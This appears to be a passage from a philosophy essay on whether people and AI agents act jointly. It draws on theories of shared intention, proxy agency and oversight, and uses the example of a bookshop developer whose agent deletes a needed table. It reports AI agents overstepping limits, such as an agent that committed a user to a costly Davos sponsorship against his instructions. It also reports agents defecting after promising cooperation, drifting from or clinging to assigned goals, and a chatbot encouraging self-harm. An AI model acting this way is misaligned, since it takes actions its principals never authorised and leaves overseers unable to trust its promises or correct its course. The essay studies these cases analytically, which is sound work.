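Another response is to weaken the condition. Roth observes that guests at a large reception move between conversations without asking permission, and that friends let their regular lunches lapse without anyone being at fault. In sexual intimacy, people insist that each partner be free to withdraw consent without the other's agreement. He suggests that a participant may withdraw if she judges she has good reason, though she might owe the others a warning, an explanation or an apology. In the earlier paper, Roth describes a range of possible rules. At one end, any change of mind is enough, and at the other, everyone must consent. In between, a participant may revise the plan by default, but the others can challenge her.

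The manager's decision is a good reason, so the developer does nothing wrong under Roth's rule. The AI agent might even help her by challenging the stop, for example by warning that it has deleted half the tables and that the site will not work in this state. For oversight, though, the stop has to take effect before any argument about it, and the developer must be free to ignore the challenge. The rule also puts her at fault if she stops on a whim. That will rarely matter, since a vague suspicion is a reason to stop, and so is wanting to check that the button works. It would matter if the AI agent decided which of her reasons were good enough.

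Of Roth's examples, sexual intimacy is the closest to what oversight needs, because either person may stop without giving a reason that satisfies the other. If the two are still acting together, an unlimited right to stop cannot by itself show that an overseer and an AI agent are not acting together.

Roth's own theory raises a different obstacle, because it implies that any commitment would run only from the AI agent to the developer. He argues that in joint action one participant can act directly on another's intention, much as people act on their own earlier decisions without making them again. Someone who then fails to follow through lets the other person down. An AI agent that takes up the developer's request resembles such a participant. The developer does not act on the AI agent's proposed plan in the same way, because she must approve it first, and Roth says that a decision settles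 nothing for another person if she has to ratify it. Roth (2018) concedes that acting on someone else's intention can look more like domination than sharing.

The remaining option is to conclude that the developer and the AI agent are not jointly committed. The better argument for this is that the developer has usually taken on no obligation to the agent that she would need to be released from. Her power to stop the work is a poor argument, because Gilbert's tests were meant for participants without authority over each other, and Gilbert allows that some authority comes from an earlier joint commitment.

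### Whether obligations are part of the intention

Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but denies that the obligations are what makes them act together. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, he distinguishes two parts of the everyday idea, what acting together is and what people who do it normally owe one another. If Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but both are insincere and intend not to keep walking, they are jointly committed on Gilbert's theory. Bratman replies that they may well owe each other something, but have no intentions that would get them to the bank. The intentions they do have would explain why the walk breaks down. He allows that obligations often help keep people's intentions in place.

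He has also argued from cases in which any obligation seems to vanish. In one, a person threatens to blow up another's house unless he agrees to play tennis. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village, and the pillager is hardly entitled to complain that his partner is slacking. Gilbert answers that these people lack moral obligations, but that she means a different kind, which comes simply from having made the commitment together. Such obligations can hold between villains or under threat, and a person may be right, all things considered, to ignore them.

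Bratman can explain many obligations using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral principle about expectations that people deliberately create in others. Gilbert objects that this principle concerns what follows from a shared intention, whereas Rom needs only to mention the intention itself to explain why Queenie can't just stop. Roth adds that the principle doesn't cover people who already know what to expect of each other and have never sought assurance.

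For an overseer, the example of the insincere walkers strongly supports Bratman's view. An AI agent could propose six steps and receive approval, yet have no tendency to follow them. Calling that a shared intention would not help the developer predict what will happen to her tables, although it might matter when she complains afterward.

Gilbert also holds that participants understand that sharing an intention obligates them. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (Michael and Butterfill, 2022) tested this by giving her hiking story to 92 people online. Some read that Ned and Olive were on their way to the top, others that both had secretly given up, and others that they were hiking separately. All rated, from 1 to 5, whether Olive's statement about "our intention" was accurate and whether the pair had a commitment and an obligation to go on. A second experiment, with 91 people, changed her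 words to "We will walk to the top of the hill." A third, with 63, used a five-set tennis match that both players had secretly decided to cut short.

| Experiment and question | No change of mind | Both secretly gave up | Separate hikers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike, "our intention": statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Hike, "our intention": commitment | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hike, "we will": statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
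| Hike, "we will": commitment | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | not used |
| Tennis: commitment | 3.70 | 2.83 | not used |

Gilbert's theory predicts no difference between the first two columns, but the ratings fell sharply in both hiking experiments. In the tennis experiment, only the fall in the commitment ratings was statistically significant. Ratings of obligation did not differ significantly in any of the three experiments. Michael and Butterfill suggest that the word "obligation" may have sounded too strong for a casual outing.

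The results count against Gilbert's reading of her own example, but they are weaker evidence about withdrawing alone, because both hikers had given up and nobody was left who still wanted to go on and could object. Readers may also have given Olive lower ratings for saying something she knew to be misleading. In the tennis story the sentence was "We are playing a 5-set match", which describes what the players are doing more than what they intend, and that might be why readers accepted it more readily.

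Michael and Butterfill also describe a 2021 study by Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar in which participants thought that someone who quits a joint action should tell her partner but need not ask permission. This is close to Roth's rule, and would require very little of an overseer. But Guido Löhr pointed out that the study asked whether people "should" give notice and whether they "have to" get permission, and the stronger wording of the second question could explain part of the difference.

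### Who could owe the developer anything

When the emails stop, the developer may tell the AI agent that it should have checked what else used the table, and the agent will probably apologize. Queenie's apology acknowledged that Rom had a claim on her, but an AI agent's apology is weak evidence that it is acknowledging a claim, because language models learn from text in which people apologize when others criticize them. The developer's complaint also works as an instruction to be more careful, so she would have a reason to make it even if the AI agent owed her nothing.

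Roth says that a legitimate target of complaint must be a sufficiently sophisticated agent in reasonably favorable circumstances, for instance not under duress. He warns that if participants must also understand their obligations as part of a joint action, young children could not act jointly, although they plainly do. AI agents are in almost the opposite position, because they can explain very well what partners owe each other but may not owe anything themselves.

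The answer depends partly on what it means to hold someone accountable, and Roth considers two accounts. On P. F. Strawson's account, people resent the ill will or indifference that another person's conduct expresses, so the developer's resentment would be misplaced if the AI agent has no attitude toward her. On Scanlon's account, she can respond by changing the relationship, for example by turning the approval prompts back on. That response makes sense with an AI agent, but it may not amount to holding the agent accountable, since she would also stop relying on a faulty smoke alarm.

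A joint commitment would have to bind the developer to the AI agent as well. If she promises it a list of tables and never sends one, her manager may complain that the job is late, but few people would say that she let the AI agent down.

Companies are more plausible partners, since they make agreements and customers can complain to them. Roth describes someone who promises an outsider that she will help two people with their project, and who therefore owes the help to the outsider, not to the two people. Similarly, if the company that develops or deploys the AI agent promises the bookshop that the agent will ask before deleting data, it owes that safeguard to the shop. Who must pay for the lost table is a separate, legal question. But the company has probably never heard of the reading lists, so it and the shop may be jointly committed to a service but not to removing this feature.

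However, the developer could be jointly committed to the removal with her colleagues at the shop, while the AI agent does much of the work. If the manager then decides to keep the reading lists and doesn't tell her, she can complain to him as Rom complains to Queenie.

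## The view that an AI agent is not a partner at all

Perhaps the developer at the bookshop shares the job of removing the reading lists only with her manager and colleagues. On this view, the AI agent is a tool she uses, as a carpenter uses a power saw, though an unusual one because it drafts plans and apologizes for mistakes.

### An instrument with goals

One of the best arguments for this view grants that machines have goals. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) makes it in reply to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that a self-driving car and the person supervising it act together. Nyholm compares them to a child and an adult robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches and would step in if necessary. The adult is responsible despite doing very little, and Nyholm thinks the car's supervisor is responsible for the same reason.

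Köhler accepts that the car pursues goals, but denies that it and its passenger do anything together. On Bratman's theory, each would have to intend that the two of them drive home. But the car can do its job if it intends only to reach an address and the passenger intends only to use the car to get there. Köhler argues that Shapiro's version for captains and crews doesn't help, because it keeps this requirement and changes only how the plans come to fit together. People already use horses and police dogs this way. The animals have goals, and the people who train and use them are responsible for the harm the animals do.

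The argument fits the overnight version of the bookshop example well, but it fits a human taxi driver equally well. She intends to drive to the address and her passenger intends to get there by taxi, yet she can act jointly with people. Köhler has therefore described an arrangement that isn't joint, whoever takes part in it, and has not shown that AI agents can't be partners. He also relies on what a machine needs to do its job, and in 2020 he was thinking mainly of cars and weapons. An AI agent that asks the developer to choose between two approaches and then builds on her answer has a plan that includes her decision, which is closer to a joint aim than anything a car needs.

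### Knowing what one is doing

Zhang and Varshney (2025) argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that AI systems cannot take part in joint action at all. They start from Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally have "practical knowledge", meaning that they know what they are doing and why without observing themselves. A man sketching a robot doesn't have to watch his hand to know what he is drawing. But if he has an AI tool draw the robot's arm and someone asks about the shading, he may have to say that this is just how the tool did it.

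The bookshop developer is in a similar position. She knows without looking that she is getting rid of the reading lists, but she learns that she is deleting a table of saved books only by reading a prompt, as a bystander would.

People also give up some practical knowledge when they work with each other. Zhang and Varshney accept this, but say that a human partner makes up for it. For example, an actor who doesn't grasp the whole script can rely on the playwright, who does. They argue that a playwright who replaces the actor with a voice program can't rely on the program in the same way, because joint action requires what the philosopher Sebastian Rödl calls "consciousness of consciousness". The playwright knows that he is writing a scene to set the mood, the actor knows that she is performing it to convey the rhythm, and each knows that the other understands they are making a play. On this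 view, each must recognize the other as a fellow subject, which takes more than predicting the other's thoughts, however accurately. Zhang and Varshney conclude that a more convincing imitation of a partner would only leave the user more isolated.

Some of this describes simpler tools than today's AI agents. Zhang and Varshney call AI-assisted tasks "static", but a developer can ask an AI agent why it included step five, dispute the answer and get a different plan. They would reply that the agent only simulates giving reasons. Their argument would then depend almost entirely on consciousness, and they admit they need stronger grounds for saying whether an AI system can be a genuine "other". They also leave open whether intentional action requires other people.

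Their practical advice doesn't depend on the answer. They suggest that people learn to do every step of a task themselves before automating it, so they know what they are handing over. A developer who had once removed a feature by hand would be more likely to ask which tables "the feature's tables" were.

### Peers and products

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the word "collaboration" for a different reason. They think it implies that the parties have similar status, or at least behave as if they do, with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility. A commercial product is not such a peer. It may have a lot of freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one human always chooses those goals, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person working with it. Most people's AI "co-workers" will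 probably belong to their employers, so Evans and colleagues regard AI at work as an extension of capital rather than labor.

The developer chose to remove the reading lists, but she probably had no say in how the company that built the AI agent trained it. Calling it a colleague could make her forget this. Still, people can share an intention without being equals. In Shapiro's examples, a captain gives orders to her crew, and hired painters did not choose to have the house painted. The argument is therefore a good reason to be careful with the word "co-worker", but a weak reason to deny that an overseer and an AI agent could share an intention.

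### Collaborating with nobody

Many users will say that working with an AI agent feels like collaboration. On Searle's theory, they can have a "we-intention", an intention to do something together, even if they have no partner. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man starts pushing a stalled car, thinking that he and its owner are pushing it together, but she is only stretching her calves before a run. On Searle's theory, the man still has a we-intention, and he would have one even if he were hallucinating and nobody was there. However, the intention is shared only if other people have suitably related intentions.

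The developer could feel that "we" are removing the feature without having a partner, so the feeling is no evidence that she has one. The feeling may also affect what she does. People who think they are pushing a car together leave some of the pushing to each other. Likewise, a developer who thinks that "we" are checking what else uses each table may leave the work to an AI agent that isn't checking.

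Searle would not count the AI agent as a partner, because he thinks we-intentions are biological. Köhler points out that removing this restriction doesn't help much. Searle treats we-intentions as basic, so his theory offers no simpler signs for telling whether a machine has one.

### What each argument needs

Someone who calls an AI agent "just a tool" may mean that it is not conscious, that it has no intentions, or that it and a person cannot recognize each other as participants. One of these claims can be true while another is false. An animal might be conscious without making plans, and Bratman thinks institutions can have intentions, though few people think institutions are conscious.

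| Argument | AI agents are not conscious | AI agents have no intentions | AI agents cannot take part in mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Varshney, using Rödl | Needed, to explain the lack of recognition | Not needed | Needed |
| Evans and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed, if their capacities are not comparable to a person's | Not needed |
| Köhler | Not needed | Not needed: they lack only the joint aim | Not needed |
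| Searle's biological view | Not needed | Needed only for we-intentions | Not needed |

None of these arguments depends on the claim that AI agents have no intentions. If that claim were true, though, it alone would defeat the planning theory's case for partnership, because the developer's intentions would have nothing in the agent to interlock with. Experiments can also do more to test this claim than the others.

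### Criteria for an intention

A functional account identifies a mental state by what it does. Köhler uses an undemanding version, on which a system has intentions if it represents how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and acts to make things match them. By this standard, the Go program AlphaGo Zero intends to win.

Bratman's norms of stability, means-end coherence and consistency require more. An AI agent that intends to remove the reading lists should not switch to redesigning the home page, and it should work out which code to remove first. If it also intends to keep the shop open during the work, it should rule out any step that takes the whole site offline. Someone who intends a result also normally stops working toward it when it comes about in another way, so if a colleague has already removed the reading lists, the AI agent should notice and stop.

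Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned this last criterion into a formal definition. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the outcome would make some other course of action just as good for it. In slightly simplified form, the condition is:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have produced it]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative policy, U is the total utility the agent is trying to maximize, and Y is a set of outcomes. The left side is the utility the agent expects from π. The right side is the utility it would expect from π′ if it got the outcomes in Y anyway. When the right side is at least as large, the agent's reason for following π was to bring about Y. Y must contain no unnecessary outcomes, which excludes side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys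 Alice's car. He would not burn down the garage if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. By the same test, the bookshop's AI agent did not intend to stop the emails.

Researchers usually can't look up an AI system's utility, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioral test, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to chew some aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended the user to get help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It gave hints when the user had said "apple", but not when the user had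 already said "banana".

The test can mislead because a sentence meant only to guarantee an outcome can change other things too. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. The definition also covers only the intention with which an agent acts. To test for an intention about the future, researchers have to look at what happens between the plan and the action.

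### Plans inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it may not have any plan for what comes later. Finding information about future words inside the model doesn't prove that it is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable, although the program plans nothing. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that researchers can detect in a model from information that the model uses.

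Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes the later word and also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. It did worse when the researchers switched off its internal features for the planned word.

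The evidence from poetry was weaker. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets and tried to steer them toward a different rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes, but they were no better at making the rest of the line lead up to the new word. Earlier research by Jack Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could do this, for example by writing a line about hunger to suit the word "rabbit". Planning improved with size in the Qwen models, and 14 billion parameters is small for 2026, so the negative results are weak evidence about the models that run today's AI agents.

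Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, tested criteria drawn from Bratman on a task closer to the bookshop's. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, 253 lists of two to four small coding jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose output encoded the next job. Using this output, they could describe the next job correctly about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line and more than 90% of the time three tokens before the model started on it. When they inserted the output into a program in another language, the model did the same job in that language in up to 96% of cases. The encoding therefore specified what to do but not how to do it, as an intention should.

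But the model does not seem to hold on to this goal, since its design prevents it from passing an internal state along for that many tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly works out the goal from the instructions and the code so far. When they made a broader set of 250 attention heads take their information from a different list of jobs, the model switched to that list's next job about 94% of the time.

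They say that whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal has to be one continuous state. That requirement seems too strict. A builder who rereads the drawings before every cut still intends to build the house, and interfering with a model's attention heads is more like tampering with the builder's memory than replacing her drawings. They also found that models of this size did not reliably keep to a goal when they met an obstacle, which is more of a problem for the planning theory.

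There is less evidence on filtering. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use. This doesn't necessarily count against filtering, since a person who has chosen one route can remember the other without reconsidering it.

### Keeping a goal over a long task

If an AI agent gets its goal from the text in front of it, the rest of that text should matter a great deal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave four models a simulated investment fund to manage. They told each model to maximize profits or to minimize emissions, then sent it news and emails that favored the other goal. When they only stated the profit goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. Telling the models that this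 was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which hardly drifted over 30 steps. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some of the others seemed to identify the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. In a further test, the researchers replaced the goal with its opposite after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal, although Claude usually switched when it could reason first.

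A model that picks up its predecessor's mistakes is less stable than Bratman requires, and one that ignores a change of instructions is too stable. But the models, all from 2025 or earlier, differed too much for these results to support a general claim about AI agents.

Stability matters most in the overnight version, because nobody is there to repeat the goal. When a session gets too long for the model, software often replaces the earlier text with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in a coding agent, cites earlier evidence that it can silently erase constraints. If the developer wrote "don't touch the saved books" and the summary leaves this out, the agent may lose that part of her plan without any sign. Agents can also stop too early. *Push Your Agent* (2026) found that even stronger commercial agents had some difficulty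 continuing until they had actually completed a large number of items.

### Doing what they say

Someone with an intention usually acts on it and can say what it is. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They cut off its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in words, its preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier. This looks like settling a question and then reporting the answer, although it also means an overseer who reads the reasoning may learn of a decision late. In three failures they describe, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately.

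Promises to others are no more reliable. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), AI agents exchanged messages while playing a repeated game in which each could cooperate or defect. Gemini sent a message that it would cooperate in the next round, and did. Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while the other cooperated. These exchanges were selected, so they show that agents sometimes act against their own messages, but not how often. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found that models' self-reported character traits don't reliably match their behavior.

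Models can also understand a person's purpose and fail to act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested six models from four families. Their internal states contained information about what the sender of a message was trying to achieve, even when the message didn't state it, but the models did not always respond accordingly. This is some evidence against Zhang and Varshney's claim that an AI system can't grasp what its user intends. Even so, the bookshop's AI agent might have represented the developer's wish to keep the emails going and still deleted the table.

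*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns that researchers who study deception by AI systems often use words like "intentionally" when their results don't justify them. The warning applies to the investment experiments, which measured only behavior. The experiments in which changing a model's internal states changed its actions are better evidence. Together they make it hard to maintain that language models have no intentions in the functional sense, although those intentions can be fragile. But in all these experiments on plans and goals, the goal was something for the model to do. None tested whether a model can intend that it and a user do something together, so Köhler's argument still stands.

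### Whether function is enough

A defender of the planning theory can reply to Zhang and Varshney that the theory needs states that coordinate the participants' plans, whether or not those states are consciously experienced.

Rödl's supporters can reply that without recognition, this is only coordination. When two self-driving cars merge into one lane, each may adjust to the other and even predict the other's predictions, but few people would say they share an intention.

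But the interlocking and openness that Bratman requires go beyond what the cars do. If the developer refused a command, an AI agent that met these conditions would respect that decision and not look for another command with the same effect. This is recognition in a functional sense. If recognition must also be conscious, Rödl's supporters have to explain what consciousness adds to acting together, apart from making the partner someone whose feelings matter.

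Suppose a machine dances a part in Searle's outdoor ballet. It waits for a dancer who is late, covers for one who stumbles, and would stop if the others gave up. Rödl would have to say that the others are dancing around it rather than with it. Dancers who had rehearsed with it for a month might disagree, and it is hard to see what further fact would show they were wrong.

A requirement of mutual recognition also applies to the human. A person who approved sixty of a human colleague's requests without reading any of them would hardly be recognizing him as a partner. The developer who approves her prompts without reading them also fails to meet the requirement, whether or not the AI agent is conscious.

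## The view that the human delegates and the AI agent acts on the human's behalf

Someone who gives a lawyer power of attorney to sell her house is delegating. She sets the goal and leaves the means to the lawyer. She isn't using the lawyer as she would use a saw, because the lawyer makes decisions and can bind her with a signature. But they aren't necessarily selling the house together either, since she may be on holiday and hear nothing until the money arrives. Delegation seems a natural description of what the bookshop developer does when she writes her request and goes home.

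Delegation might still be a loose form of joint action. Several philosophers think the usual conditions for joint action are too strict, mainly because young children act jointly without meeting them. An AI agent that doesn't meet the usual conditions might meet looser ones.

### Less demanding kinds of joint action

Elisabeth Pacherie proposes a "lite" version of shared intention in *Intentional joint agency* (2013). Most accounts require participants to have thoughts about each other's thoughts, which small children find hard. Pacherie instead uses team reasoning, an idea from the economist Michael Bacharach. Suppose two friends lose each other in a museum, and each could wait in the pleasant café or at the noisy entrance. A friend who asks "What should I do?" can conclude only "Go to the café if she will." If both ask "What should we do?", the answer is obviously the café. This requires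 them to think of themselves as a group, but neither has to work out what the other is thinking.

AI agents need this concession less than children do, since language models can already represent what a user is trying to achieve. Pacherie still requires that an agent identify with a group, which is harder to establish for an AI agent. An AI agent can easily write "we", so better evidence would be that it passed up the quickest way to finish its own task because that way made the whole project worse. The developer would also have to see herself and the AI agent as a group, and in the overnight version she may think of it much as she thinks of a scheduled backup.

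Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* drops the requirement that participants have plans. Small children and many animals pursue goals without planning far ahead, and Asarnow asks how much they could do together. He imagines a series of creatures, the simplest of which has beliefs about what others do but no desires about it, like a player in a game theory textbook who cares only about his own payoff. A more sociable creature also wants others to act with it, so it might coax or help them. A still more sophisticated one has desires about what goes on in the others' minds.

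Asarnow argues that two creatures of this last kind can walk down Fifth Avenue together. Each most wants both of them to walk, because both want to, and wants each to keep walking only if the other does. Each also wants to respond to the other, and wants neither of them to do anything that conflicts with what the other most wants. Both correctly believe all this about each other.

These creatures could never plan a party together. Asarnow replies that two people who bump into each other and chat for six blocks don't plan anything either, yet they clearly walk together. Their desires might also fade halfway down the street, so he counts only cases where the desires last and lead to action. He doubts that "shared agency" refers to a single phenomenon and regards this as one kind among several.

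On this account, an AI agent whose goals would drift over a long night could still share a ten-minute hunt for a bug, since the relevant desires need only last as long as the hunt. But Asarnow removes a condition that AI agents meet fairly well and keeps one that they may not meet. The bookshop's AI agent could draw up six steps, but it is much less clear that it wanted the developer to take part in the removal rather than just wanting the reading lists gone.

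In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby think that some interactions with artificial systems fall between tool use and full social interaction, and they reject two reasons for ruling this out. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that nobody can have one belief without a whole network of them. To intend to pour coffee, for example, someone must believe that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. Strasser and Wilby reply that children acquire this network gradually, so there is no sharp line between those who can act intentionally and those who can't. Searle claimed that mental states are biological, but Strasser and Wilby suggest that the way living things realize agency may be only one of several.

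One proposal sets less demanding conditions for collaboration for the machine than for the human. Both must still pursue the same goal, so someone who helps make a sauce only because a chef is holding a gun on him isn't collaborating. Moral responsibility is also unequal, because only the human is a full moral agent.

One of their reasons for treating machines differently is weaker now. They held that we can explain an artificial system by its beliefs and goals only within the domain its makers designed it for, but the same AI agent may now write code, answer email and negotiate with strangers. Their conditions, which are lower for the machine than for the human, don't depend on this reason. The bookshop's AI agent probably meets the machine's conditions, at least while it is planning with the developer. In the overnight version, the developer doesn't meet the human's conditions, because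 she is asleep.

### Who defers to whom

People who work on a large task together rarely all know the whole plan. The philosopher Ben Laurence allows for this in *An Anscombian approach to collective action* (2011), which extends Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?" to groups. Zhang and Varshney illustrate his conditions with a ship in a storm. Someone suitably placed, such as the captain, must know without observation what the crew is trying to do. A sailor may not know why he has to haul a particular rope now, but he can defer to the captain, who does. As long as what he does also makes sense as part of what the crew is doing, he can act intentionally with the others.

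When the question is about the goal, the AI agent is in the sailor's position. It can explain the removal only by pointing to the developer's request, while she knows why the shop retired the reading lists. But if a colleague asks why a particular table has to go, the developer must ask the AI agent. Unlike a captain, who could usually judge a rope for herself, an overseer often can't judge the agent's choice, because it may have read thousands of lines of code that she has never opened. So she defers to the AI agent about means, as it defers to her about ends, and she will probably defer more as AI agents improve.

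People often defer to each other. Zhang and Varshney describe business partners who rely on each other's expertise, but they deny that anyone can defer to an AI system in this way, because they think it has no understanding to defer to. That seems too strong for matters of detail. If the developer asks which parts of the program use a table and gets a correct answer, she can rely on it regardless of what the AI agent is conscious of.

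A bigger problem is that deference can hide what neither side knows. If the developer had asked about the table of saved books, the AI agent might well have answered, correctly, that the shop built it for the reading lists. She could then have assumed that the agent had checked for other uses, while the agent took her approval to mean that no other uses mattered. The removal would still be a collective action on Laurence's account, which requires someone to know the group's purposes but not every side effect.

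The sleeping developer may even know that the reading lists are being deleted. Some philosophers think that a captain who orders her sailors to clean the cabin floors can know, from the order alone, that the floors will be clean. But she can know this only if her crew reliably follows orders, and she can't know from the order what they will throw away while cleaning.

Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that machines collaborate with the people who supervise them, a view Köhler rejects. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting on her own. But if she rakes leaves because the parent told her to, and the parent watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm says they are acting together, even if the child does all the raking. Similarly, a self-driving car drives to a destination that someone else chose, under the authority of someone who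 can take over.

Nyholm adds that the car is not a responsible agent, because it can't discuss its reasons, defend what it did or take responsibility for it. Today's AI agents can do the first two, and an agent that defends step five of its plan will sometimes be right. Few people would conclude that it can therefore take the blame for the lost table, so being responsible must require more than giving good reasons for what one did.

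His account is hard to apply to the overnight version, because the developer set the goal but isn't watching. The company that built the AI agent might count as a supervisor instead. Nyholm allows this for a carmaker that monitors and updates its cars, since the traveler sets the goal and the company determines the means. To find out who is responsible, he suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who broadly understands how it works. At the bookshop, the developer can stop the AI agent, the company shaped its behavior, and nobody is observing it at three in the morning.

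De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, argues that cases like this bring back the worry that nobody is clearly responsible, because several people can be involved without obviously collaborating. The developer and the company here have no common plan for the reading lists.

Nyholm also infers too quickly that acting for someone is acting with her. If the parent hired a gardener and watched him rake the leaves, he would be pursuing her goal under her supervision, but it would be odd for her to say that they had raked the leaves together.

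### Acting through someone else

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how what one person does can count as something another person has done. For example, a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers. The lawyers' act counts as the corporation's because the corporation has authorized them to do certain things within limits, and because the people they deal with accept the arrangement. If the court had not recognized them as the corporation's lawyers, the corporation would not have filed for bankruptcy.

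Suppose Ludwig gives someone power of attorney over his investments and lets her use her own judgment. He counts as buying whatever shares she buys. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares. Whether he is to blame when a purchase goes wrong is a separate question. Garcia-Godinez observes that philosophers have rarely examined how responsibility divides between principals and proxies, even in ordinary cases, such as a landlord selling through a real estate agent.

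It is uncertain whether an AI agent can be a proxy in this sense. Ludwig means roles that people accept and carry out intentionally, such as lawyer or spokesperson. He contrasts these with the role of a prisoner of war, which others impose and enforce with threats. An AI agent follows instructions because of how a company trained it, not because it accepted a role or fears punishment.

The account also explains less of the bookshop example than one might expect. Announcing, buying and signing can be done through a proxy because they depend on other people's recognition, whereas deleting a table works whether or not anyone has authorized it. Ludwig notes that you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it, although you can cause it to be buttered. In the same way, the developer caused the deletion, but the AI agent wasn't representing her to anyone. It's different when an AI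 agent writes to strangers and makes promises.

### The speaking slot at Davos

The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reprints a New York Times report of such a case. One evening in January, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny startup in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to bed. The agent, which ran on a platform called Tasklet, looked for people connected with the event and texted them. It tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet. After a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, it succeeded.

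It had also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Andrew Lee, Tasklet's founder, says in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. Neither report quotes Heyneman's message, so it is hard to tell whether that happened here. If he asked for a speaking slot and also said not to spend much, and the only slots left were for sponsors, no plan could have satisfied both instructions. A human assistant would probably have waited until morning and asked which mattered more, because Heyneman hadn't given permission to drop either one.

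In Ludwig's terms, Heyneman was intentionally seeking a place at Davos through the AI agent, but he didn't intentionally sponsor anything. Whether the promise counted as his depends partly on the other party. The organizers treated it as his, though neither report mentions whether the businessman knew he was negotiating with a program. Similarly, under the law, a human agent who exceeds her instructions can still bind her principal if the principal's conduct gave the other party good reason to think she had the authority.

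### Finding the step that nobody authorized

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* applies Bratman's conditions without treating AI systems as full participants, and uses Davos as a test case. Its framework distinguishes tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift, and divides joint planning by who follows whom.

| Kind of interaction | Who plans | Closest legal comparison | Yao's example |
|---|---|---|---|
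| Tool use | The person controls each step | Defective products and missing warnings | A calculator or text editor |
| Joint planning: the AI agent follows the person | The person sets the goal and the AI agent chooses the means | A client and an independent contractor | The Davos sponsorship |
| Joint planning: the person follows the AI system | The AI system recommends and the person carries it out, or declines to | A professional who relies on a consultant | Lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented |
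| Autonomous drift | The AI system changes its aims without checking with anyone | An employee who abandons the job for purposes of his own | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage a vulnerable user to harm himself |

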